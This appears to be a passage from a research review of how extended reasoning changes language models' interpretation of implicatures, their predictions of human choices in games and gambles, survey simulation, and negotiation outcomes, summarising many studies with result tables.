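The same checks weaken most of the results that showed a shift towards the pragmatic reading. Of the four open models that shifted this way, two mostly became more likely to answer "yes", and the other two became more literal in the three-option version. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise in pragmatic answers also came from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more pragmatic under both wordings. DeepSeek-V4 answered only the yes-or-no version, so its rise could reflect either a more pragmatic reading or a greater tendency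 to answer "yes". GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not about "some". The literal shift is therefore common in open models, but closed models vary too much to support a general rule.

### A second test, with cancellations

In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift with a different test, ImplicatureX. It contains 271 remarks that imply something, each with a follow-up that cancels the implication. For example, one speaker says that some places "nail them for tax" and then adds, "I think they all do that now." A model counts as recognising the implication if it rates "some, but not all" as more likely true than false after the first remark. It counts as recognising the cancellation if that rating drops after the follow-up.

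| Accuracy without → with thinking (%) | "Not all" recognised | Its cancellation recognised | Indirect answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 → 80.4 | 82.6 → 95.7 | 32.6 → 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1 → 58.7 | 67.4 → 97.8 | 67.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 → 93.5 | 97.8 → 97.8 | 70.8 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4 → 67.4 | 89.1 → 91.3 | 67.4 → 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 → 82.6 | 87.0 → 93.5 | 76.4 → 80.6 |
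| People | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |

With thinking, the models correctly gave up "not all" more readily when the speaker withdrew it, but they also accepted it less often when the speaker hadn't. Only 46 items involve "some", so the drops amount to one item for Qwen3-32B, three for GPT-5.4 and 14 for Qwen3-14B. The open models could think for only 512 tokens. When Kou and colleagues reran the test on Qwen3-8B, recognition fell from 100% to 89.9% with that cap and to 65.2% when the model could finish thinking. This fits their finding that most of the shift comes late.

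The indirect answers in the table come from short exchanges that researchers wrote. On 50 implications from real telephone conversations, thinking made little difference to the two GPT models' scores, which were at or below 50% either way. People scored 78%.

### How different are people and models?

Extra processing made people slightly more pragmatic and many models much more literal, but the experiments with people and those with models used different sentences and questions. When Kou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", it gave the literal answer 96.7% of the time even without thinking, so thinking could make its answers only slightly more literal. De Neys and Schaeken's students gave the pragmatic response more often, rejecting about three-quarters of such sentences.

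The amounts of thinking aren't comparable either. The students took about six seconds per sentence, and nobody asked them to argue through their answers. Qwen3-8B also became more pragmatic at first, and fell below its starting level only after more than 512 tokens. Perhaps people would also start interpreting sentences literally if they had to write a page about whether "some" allows "all". An experiment could easily test this, but until then, the contrast may only reflect a difference in the amount of thinking.

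### Where thinking helps

Thinking mostly helped with meanings that depend on context. In one question from *Entertain, then Cancel*, someone considering a job change is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and answers that work has been boring. The model has to say whether that means yes. On this set of questions, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested did significantly worse with thinking. Qwen3-8B also gained 10.7 points on metaphors.

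Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, reports large gains on a related kind of question. The benchmark has 100 short puzzles in 20 categories, all of which should be easy for people. Extended thinking raised scores on "pragmatic/social intent" by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, each model's largest gain in any category. Tang suggests that the model's first answer takes the question too literally and that thinking gives it a chance to reconsider. But the category has only five questions. The 300 responses per model work out to three attempts per question, so the gains are four and five more correct answers out of 15. Thinking also lowered scores in some other categories by similar amounts, including 20 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles about tricky wording.

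Thinking doesn't make models literal about everything. Kou and colleagues propose that models spend much of their thinking checking what the words strictly imply. That check counts against reading "some" as "not all". But the strict meaning of "I wore gloves" doesn't answer the detective's question, so the model has to use the context. This explains the split well, though it is an interpretation of the results that the experiments didn't measure directly. A later section considers whether late reasoning also overwrites good first answers in other tasks.

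### When a literal reading is a mistake

Whether the literal reading is wrong depends on the question. If the question is whether "Some students passed" could be true when everyone passed, the literal answer is correct. But the literal reading is unhelpful to a colleague deciding whether to book a room for resits, because the teacher's statement was a good reason to book one. Most of the questions in *Entertain, then Cancel* are about what the speaker believes, which favours the pragmatic reading. Those in ImplicatureX are about whether an interpretation is true or false, which invites a more literal answer.

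A model may also choose "not all" without working out anything about the speaker. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked models about the same statements without showing them the remarks. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still chose "not all" every time. That's a reasonable guess, since few things are true of every place or person, but it means a perfect score doesn't show that a model understood the speaker. A lower score with thinking may sometimes mean that the model has stopped relying on this guess.

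Varying what the speaker knows gives a better test. If the teacher has marked only half the exams, "some students passed" no longer suggests that anyone failed. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either everything or only part, and a panel of annotators judged 24 of them. The panel found "some" misleading in every case where the speaker had checked everything and knew that "all" was true, and acceptable in every case where the speaker had checked only part. Even with thinking, Qwen3-32B barely distinguished the two, with a gap of 4.2 points. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 84.0 points at low effort but only 62.5 at high effort. This drop is clearer evidence of harm than a shift towards the literal reading, because the speaker's knowledge should change the answer and it had less effect at high effort, though the result comes from a single model.

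### Where the literal reading comes from

Training can also change how a model reads "some" before it does any thinking. Kou and colleagues compared versions of the same models saved at different stages of training. The base version of OLMo-3, an open model, chose "not all" 75.6% of the time. That rate fell to 39.7% after developers trained the model on examples of written reasoning, but was 78.2% when they instead applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base version. In Tülu-3, another open model, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% when developers trained it to produce preferred answers. In a small Qwen model, the rate rose from 41.0% for the base version to 85.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

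These results don't support Kou and colleagues' prediction that reinforcement learning with checkable answers would be the cause, and no single kind of training explains all three models. But the comparison does show why a small effect of thinking can be misleading. In OLMo-3, the loss from thinking shrank from 32.1 points to 2.6 during reinforcement learning, while the answers without thinking became more literal. By the end, thinking did little harm because the model was already reading "some" literally without it.

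### Answering from early reasoning

If the pragmatic reading appears early and then disappears, a program could take the early answer. Kou and colleagues tried this for questions about what a speaker who says "some" or "or" believes, using the model's answer after its first 128 tokens. On new questions, the share of pragmatic answers rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a related DeepSeek model, so both still missed the pragmatic reading most of the time. Accuracy on questions with a literal answer couldn't change, because the program left those questions alone. On a different set of questions, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 38.8% of the time with thinking off, so turning thinking off for such questions might work better.

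Changing the content of the reasoning had a larger effect in one case. When Kou and colleagues began Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model chose "not all" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% with normal reasoning and 39.7% with none. An equally long sentence about careful step-by-step reasoning raised the figure only to 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intentions reversed less than half of the drop that came with reasoning. These tests were small and preliminary, but they suggest that a model can reason at length without taking the speaker literally if its reasoning starts with why the speaker chose those words.

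## Predicting what other people will choose

A listener can usually work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker chose the words for a good reason. It is riskier to assume that people have good reasons for their choices in a bet or a game, because they often don't choose what a careful analysis would recommend. Someone who correctly works out the best choice can therefore predict badly by expecting everyone else to make it.

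### The number-guessing game

In a well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50, and so guesses 33.3. If the others think of that too, the average will be 33.3 and the best guess is 22.2. A third step of this reasoning gives 14.8, and unlimited steps give 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by changing only their own guess.

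Now suppose that half of a large group take one step and half take two. The average is 27.8, so the target is 18.5.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.0 | 18.5 |

A player who guesses zero loses even to those who took only one step of reasoning. The logic that leads to zero is valid if everyone follows it to the end, but these players don't. More thought could also fix the mistake, since a player who asks how far the others are likely to go might arrive at 18.5.

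Level-k models describe players by how many steps of reasoning they take. As *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explains, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level below. In experiments, the most common guesses are those of levels 1 and 2, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), while game theorists guess numbers closer to zero.

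Cognitive-hierarchy models assume, more realistically, that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites estimates that people take about 1.5 steps on average. In the standard model, that average implies three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. Across all levels, the average guess is about 33.5 and the target about 22.3, so a guess of zero would again be far too low.

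### Language models as players

Language models can make the same mistake. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, studied how models play this game against different kinds of opponent. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimated how logically people would play, whether they were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

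Other models have reasoned too little. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the models' guesses corresponded to levels 0 to 1, lower than earlier experiments had found in people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people playing against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 tended to choose lower numbers than they did against other people. Both models had guessed 50, so people overestimated them. This did not hurt their results, because in a three-player game against two guesses of 50, any lower number wins, including zero.

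These results show that a model can misjudge how far its opponents will reason, but not that written reasoning is the cause. A good test would tell the model how far its opponent reasons and check whether it goes exactly one step further. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) sets up such a test for four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one condition, the models read a description of the opponent's reasoning, and in another they see only its past moves. But every model that supported reasoning had it turned on, so the test can't show whether those models would have done better without it.

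### Predicting which gamble people will take

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in a separate study, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The standard rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People often depart from this rule. For example, they tend to take risks for a small chance of a large gain but avoid risks when a gain is likely.

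The researchers used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The table compares the models' predictions with people's choices and with the expected-value rule. A lower squared error means a better prediction.

| Direct → step by step | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value | Squared error in predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.128 → 0.197 |
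| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.114 → 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.93 | 0.137 → 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.199 → 0.164 |

With written reasoning, all four models predicted that people would follow the rational rule much more closely. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, while the predictions of Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers tested only with reasoning, had a correlation of 0.76. The models also seemed able to predict less rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

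But the same table shows that written reasoning improved the correlation between predictions and people's real choices for all four models. When they answered directly, the models predicted those choices poorly and also applied the rational rule poorly. GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Assuming that people are rational is a mistake, but it can still give better predictions than ignoring the probabilities.

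The squared errors are less favourable to reasoning, probably because of how the models expressed uncertainty. For the first three models, Liu and colleagues averaged many direct answers per problem, which could give a prediction such as 55%. With reasoning, they took just one answer, because the models had given the same answer every time in a trial on 1,000 problems. A single answer amounts to a prediction of 0% or 100%. If 60% of people choose the first gamble, a prediction of 100% is right about which gamble is more popular but has a squared error of 0.16, while an uninformative 50% has an error of 0.01. For GPT-4o, which gave one answer per problem in both conditions, reasoning reduced the error. So reasoning seems to have made the models better at telling which gamble was more popular, but worse at showing how divided people were.

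Liu and colleagues also asked models to estimate the percentage of people choosing each gamble, and to choose as if they were participants. Reasoning also shifted the answers towards expected value in both versions, though slightly less for percentages.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same choices, so we can't tell whether people would have done better than the models. People may share the models' bias, since an earlier study they cite found that people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others really were.

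### Inferring wants from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone wants from what they chose. Someone who takes one sweet over a bag of three others probably likes it a lot, but taking it when nothing else is on offer reveals much less. The models compared 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against one made by people.

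Written reasoning helped every model on this task. GPT-4o's correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.97 when the person was choosing between sweets, and from 0.51 to 0.87 when the person had to choose between electric shocks.

The model's inferences could match people's and still be wrong. They were scored against what other people inferred, and people also tend to assume that a choice reveals a sensible preference. If the chooser had simply grabbed the nearest bag, both the people and the model would have been wrong.

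### Do newer models expect too much of people?

Much of the newer evidence on gambles concerns what models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than a sure amount, and 3% of the time when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 84% and 11% of the time, and the older GPT-4o mini 83% and 54%. The two newer models follow expected value closely, but they may still be able to predict that people don't.

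Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern when they tested models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models responded more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

Telling a model to behave like a person can also overcorrect, evidently because the model can be misled by a stereotype of people as irrational. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested increasingly strong instructions of this kind. The strongest brought the model closest to human behavior overall, but about a third of the biases the model then predicted didn't appear in the human experiments.

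### Simulating a whole population

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents need the right spread of answers as well as the most common one. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that answers "support" every time matches the majority but leaves out the other 40%.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys, and asked models what share of people would choose each option. They scored each prediction roughly as

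*S* = 100 × (1 − *D*(people, model) / *D*(people, equal split)),

where *D* is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than dividing the answers equally among the options. If 80% of people choose the first of two options, an equal split is 30 points off. A prediction of 95% is 15 points off and scores 50. The actual score divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, so that questions with nearly even answers don't produce extreme values.

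More reasoning made little difference:

| Model and comparison | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or on | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| o4-mini, low or high effort | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1, direct or step by step | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct or step by step | 32.9 | 33.2 |

With step-by-step prompts, two scores fell and two rose, all by less than 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that these prompts make models too rational to imitate people, who often rely on quick rules of thumb, but the scores show little harm to explain. Because the scores are averages over varied datasets, they could still hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

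*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also found small effects. The study gave three open models the past answers of 500 people from a long-running German survey and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. On average, thinking changed each model's accuracy by no more than two percentage points. It helped two of the models tell people apart, raising the correlation between predicted and real answers across people by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4. For Ministral 3, the correlation fell by a non-significant 0.015. Only Gemma 4 used the same weights with and without thinking, so the other two comparisons may partly reflect differences in training. Thinking also made predictions between 3 and 21 times slower. The amount of information mattered more than thinking did. Going from basic demographics to the full set of past answers raised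 accuracy by about five percentage points and the correlation by about 0.22.

### Training to reason and reasoning on the spot

Training seems to have a more consistent effect than written reasoning on how closely models match people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses from 208,000 people in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability a model gave to each person's response, and compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further.

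Models trained to reason matched people's responses less well than their base models did, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap was 0.11. These differences are small, but the base models did better in nearly every comparison. The gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap, because the further-trained models were also worse at picking the response a person would give.

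However, none of these models wrote out reasoning before predicting a response. The results show that training a model to reason can make its immediate predictions less human-like, but they do not show how it predicts after reasoning. Such training need not have this effect. When Binz and colleagues tested a model trained on human responses from earlier experiments, it also matched people better on new tasks.

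Hu and colleagues found that instruction training improved models' scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, but lowered them where opinion was most divided. This would make sense if the training teaches models to favour one best answer.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found instead that with extended reasoning, models used evidence better and their strategies became more like people's. In their game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the other three turn red half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. People identified it in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy.

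This result conflicts less with the results on gambles than it seems to. People play the button game fairly well, so a model that plays closer to the best strategy also plays more like people. When people choose between gambles, they often depart from the expected-value rule, so following it more closely can make a model less like them. The button game is also weak evidence about social inference, because a model doesn't have to predict anyone's choices to play it. All these studies use separate answers or solitary play. The next section covers simulated negotiations, where each choice affects the next.

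### Giving less is not a failure to understand others

Deliberation might also change how generous people are. In a public goods game, four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot is doubled and divided equally, so each dollar returns 50 cents to the player who gave it. All four double their money if they all give everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own. A player who keeps their money may still have predicted the others' choices perfectly.

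Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported that people gave more in a public goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. They suggested that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, while thinking gives them time to notice that it loses them money in the game.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories. Across all participants, people under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those under time pressure gave 10.4 points more. But this comparison excludes about two-thirds of the people under time pressure, because they missed the deadline, and few of those told to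 wait. It so compares quick deciders with almost everyone, and quick deciders may be more generous, or more confused about the rules, whatever the deadline. The replication therefore gives no good reason to think that time pressure makes people cooperate.

The effect in language models looks much larger. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that GPT-4o shared its points in 96% of public goods games, and the reasoning model o1 in only 20%. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but prompting GPT-4o to reason in several steps also made it share much less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. Because the human effect didn't replicate, explaining the models' behaviour as a copy of human psychology would be a mistake.

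Whether this counts as harm depends on the measure. Keeping the money raises a player's own payoff in a single game but lowers the group's. It may also make a model more like people, since *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to be more cooperative than people. To find out whether reasoning also affects social inference, researchers could ask a model to predict the other players' contributions before it makes its own. If reasoning lowers the model's contribution but not the accuracy of its predictions, then it has made the model less generous without impairing its social inference.

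## Negotiating

A player who correctly predicts what the others will do still has to decide how to respond, and in a negotiation that decision is most of the task. A negotiator has to work out what the other side wants, use that to make offers that also serve their own interests, and reach agreement before time runs out. Deliberation might help with one of these and not the others, so a bad deal doesn't by itself show poor social inference.

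Suppose a buyer and a seller have settled the price of a car, but not the delivery date or the warranty. Immediate delivery is worth 80 points to the buyer, and a full warranty is worth 20. The seller prefers late delivery, worth 20 points, and no warranty, worth 80. They can also compromise on either issue, in which case each gets half their points for it.

| Agreement | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
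| Both issues end halfway | 50 | 50 |
| Immediate delivery, no warranty | 80 | 80 |
| Immediate delivery, half the warranty | 90 | 40 |

If neither side knows what the other wants, they may well meet halfway on both issues. If they trade, each giving up the issue that matters less to them, they each gain 30 points. In the last row, the seller correctly understands that the buyer wants the car quickly, but agrees to that without asking for anything in return and loses ten points as a result.

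### When thinking about the other side helps people

Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, had people divide limited resources. Those who considered the other parties' point of view named a smaller share as fair for themselves, but then took more than those who did not, because they expected the others to be selfish. This happened in competitive situations but not in cooperative ones.

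*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports a benefit from trying to imagine what the other side is thinking. In one negotiation, the owner of a petrol station wanted more money than the buyer could pay, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the owner would later need a job, and the buyer would need people to run the station. Buyers told to imagine the owner's thoughts found a deal more often than buyers without that instruction. Telling buyers to imagine the owner's feelings instead worked less well.

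The tasks differed in how people could use their thoughts about the other side. When people divided a resource, anything one party took left less for the rest, so guesses about the others mainly affected how much each party claimed. At the petrol station, thinking about the owner's needs gave the buyer something to offer. The buyer could also ask questions, which may matter because imagining someone's perspective doesn't by itself make guesses about them more accurate. People in the first study responded selfishly because they were pessimistic about others, much as models make errors by overestimating how rational others are.

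### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, ran a larger version of the car example with language models. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, and each copy had its own randomly drawn priorities. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each row of the table shows average results from 100 negotiations, on a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

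| Who had the other side's list | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but the seller got no advantage from the extra information.

To check whether the agents had understood the other side, Cosentino and colleagues had another model extract the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the informed agents' beliefs about the other side's main priorities were right. Their instructions listed those priorities, so this mostly means that they remembered the list. Agents without a list had to infer the priorities from the conversation, and they also did better than chance.

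The agents then made poor use of what they knew. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. Offers that included a concession rarely improved the terms that mattered most to the side conceding. For example, sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior got a price within about $1,000 of what sellers got when the buyer gave way. The first price named was a far better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price.

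The researchers then made both agents plan a trade before every offer by writing down what they would give and what they wanted in return. This was explicit deliberation about the missing step, but it didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides had lists, negotiations also failed more often with plans than without them, 20 times in 100 instead of 13. That increase could be chance, since the condition with no lists and no plans had 13 failures in one experiment and 5 in the other.

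The models wrote out reasoning in every condition, so we can't tell whether they would have bargained better or worse without it. Their tendency to please may come from how developers train them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model often treated agreement as valuable in itself and conceded too easily. After reinforcement learning on negotiation tasks, it scheduled fewer meetings, but the share at the worst possible time for its user fell from 63% to 35%. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning about the opponent can help. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports better results for GPT-4o as a buyer when its reasoning explicitly covered the seller's costs, profits and likely next move.

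### Using a strong position

Models can also fail to use a bargaining advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so any price in that range was acceptable to both. People typically settled on $230,000. Two of the models, playing both sides, typically settled on $225,000, and the other two on $226,300 and $228,500.

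Every price in that range divides the same $10,000 between buyer and seller, so a low price favors the buyer without reducing the total gain. The results were more worrying when the researchers gave one side a stronger position, such as a good alternative and plenty of time. With background information about the house, o4-mini typically sold at $226,300 when the seller was strong and at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, when the buyer was strong. A negotiator who understood the value of a stronger position would have sold for more when the seller was strong than when the buyer was.

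Of the four models, only o4-mini was trained to reason, and its price in the basic negotiation was closer to the human price than those of two other models. So these results provide little evidence that reasoning was at fault. Shah and colleagues also concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models from one company. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that leading models gained about as much in total as people did in the same trading games, but played more conservatively.

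### Notes that led to agreement

Andric studied whether groups of models reach agreement. Five agents negotiated limits on banks' trading or a plan for emergency power cuts. They had up to 15 turns, and on each turn one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If they didn't settle, an authority decided for them. Under a fixed rule, a run counted as an agreement if at least two agents kept conceding near the end, or if almost all the closing moves were support.

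| What the agents had | Runs | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither notes nor built-in reasoning | 180 | 1 |
| Built-in reasoning | 135 | 0 |
| Short notes that they wrote themselves | 180 | 141 |

314 of the 315 runs without notes ended with the authority deciding. The notes were private and had five headings: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. The agent rewrote them every turn, with at most five sentences under each heading.

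Built-in reasoning did not help here. The three model families with a reasoning mode reached no agreements with it on or off, so these runs could not show whether reasoning does harm. The one scenario in which DeepSeek's agents had both notes and reasoning is a better test. They agreed in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with notes alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

Writing notes is also explicit deliberation, so one form of it did help a great deal. The content seems to matter more than the amount. Agents given more room to write, free-form private thinking or notebooks with other headings never reached an agreement. Agents given a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained also reached none, and they made a counter-proposal on all 225 turns. Andric suggests that the five headings help an agent see when a deal is close, much as human negotiators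 keep track of the talks, but the experiments didn't test that explanation directly.

Reasoning did change how the failures looked. In the power-cut scenario, DeepSeek's agents varied their moves and softened their positions in 93% of runs, but every run still ended with one party rejecting a core demand. GPT-5.2's agents with reasoning made counter-proposals on every turn of every run. Someone who skimmed the transcripts might mistake DeepSeek's agents for realistic negotiators.

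### Was holding out a mistake?

The authority's decision carried no penalty for the parties, so an agent that expected a favourable ruling had little reason to concede. Andric's main reply is that simple programs using textbook strategies often reached agreement under the same rules. One that conceded more as the deadline approached succeeded in 14 of 15 runs. A program that never conceded failed every time, as did one that conceded only after someone else had. Andric adds that the notes produced agreements with the deadline unchanged, and that agents holding out on purpose would have no reason to explore and soften as DeepSeek's did.

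These replies show that agreement was possible, but not that it benefited the parties. The scenarios have no scores, so we can't say whether a party did better by conceding or by waiting for the authority. The rule for counting agreements also relies on late concessions, so a group of programs that concede late will almost automatically count as successful. And a party that is holding out may still soften a little to look reasonable. So holding out may have served the agents' own interests.

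Even with notes, the models still imitated people poorly, which is the failure that most concerns Andric. The scenarios imitate negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency brings the affected parties together to work out a rule. About a third of those proceedings reach full consensus, but the models with notes agreed too often, and Gemini reached compromises in nearly every run.

Reasoning models can reach agreement when each deal has a clear value to them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five parties again had up to 15 rounds, but each could compare a deal's value with what it would get by walking away. Two reasoning models agreed in over 94% of the basic games. The models without reasoning often accepted deals worth less to them than walking away. Because these are different models, the comparison isn't clean evidence that reasoning helps, but it suggests Andric's result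 depends heavily on the set-up.

Ali (2026) found in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* that ready-made information can also work if it bears directly on the choice. In each game, copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy proposed one of four plans, and any of the three could veto it. Two of the plans would have benefited everyone, but the proposer picked one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When it could see how many groups would gain under each plan, it picked one of those two in 31 of 60. Andric's summary described only what had happened so far, so the agents still had to work out what to offer next.

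Even 31 of 60 is about what random choice would achieve. The voters, by contrast, approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and a group's representative voted no every time a plan would have reduced that group's points. The proposer knew the payoffs and knew that it needed three yes votes, so it had all the information it needed. It either failed to foresee the vetoes or foresaw them and made the offer anyway.

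### With and without reasoning

Few studies compare payoffs for the same model with its reasoning on and off. The most direct comparison is *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial and open models on negotiation games in several languages. Reasoning improved the outcomes but required much more computation.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied the amount of reasoning instead. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each side's profit also counted for less with every extra round. GPT-5.2 played both sides in 240 negotiations at each effort setting:

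| Effort | Rounds to a deal | Possible profit achieved | The same, after the cost of delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

With more effort, the agents reached deals faster and so lost less profit to delay. Effort didn't significantly change the total profit before delay losses or how the two sides split it. But even at low effort, the agents had to write some private reasoning with every offer, so this compares less deliberation with more, not deliberation with intuition.

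In both studies, the model negotiated against itself. If extra reasoning makes buyer and seller equally better at bargaining, the split between them may not change. To find out whether reasoning gives a negotiator an advantage, researchers would have to turn it on for only one side, then swap the roles.

Reasoning might also help negotiators avoid simple mistakes. Liang and Xu told all nine of their models never to accept a loss. Yet in games where both sides were equally patient, one party lost money in 54% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's. These were the only two models without a reasoning mode, and the rate was at most 2% for each of the other seven. They were also among the oldest and weakest models, so the lack of reasoning may not be the cause. But avoiding a loss partly depends on arithmetic, and *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) found that step-by-step prompts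 helped with several arithmetic tasks in negotiations.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest body of data, from a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth made more deals but got a smaller share of the value in each, which is consistent with the results for the accommodating sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study.

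In the best all-round entry, the agent had to prepare in writing by going through its goals, the value of each item, its price limits, the other side's likely priorities and the possible strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how positively the other agents rated the experience. Like Andric's notes, this was deliberation with a fixed list of topics. But it was a single entry, and nobody tested the same instructions without the preparation, so we can't say how much of its success came from reasoning.

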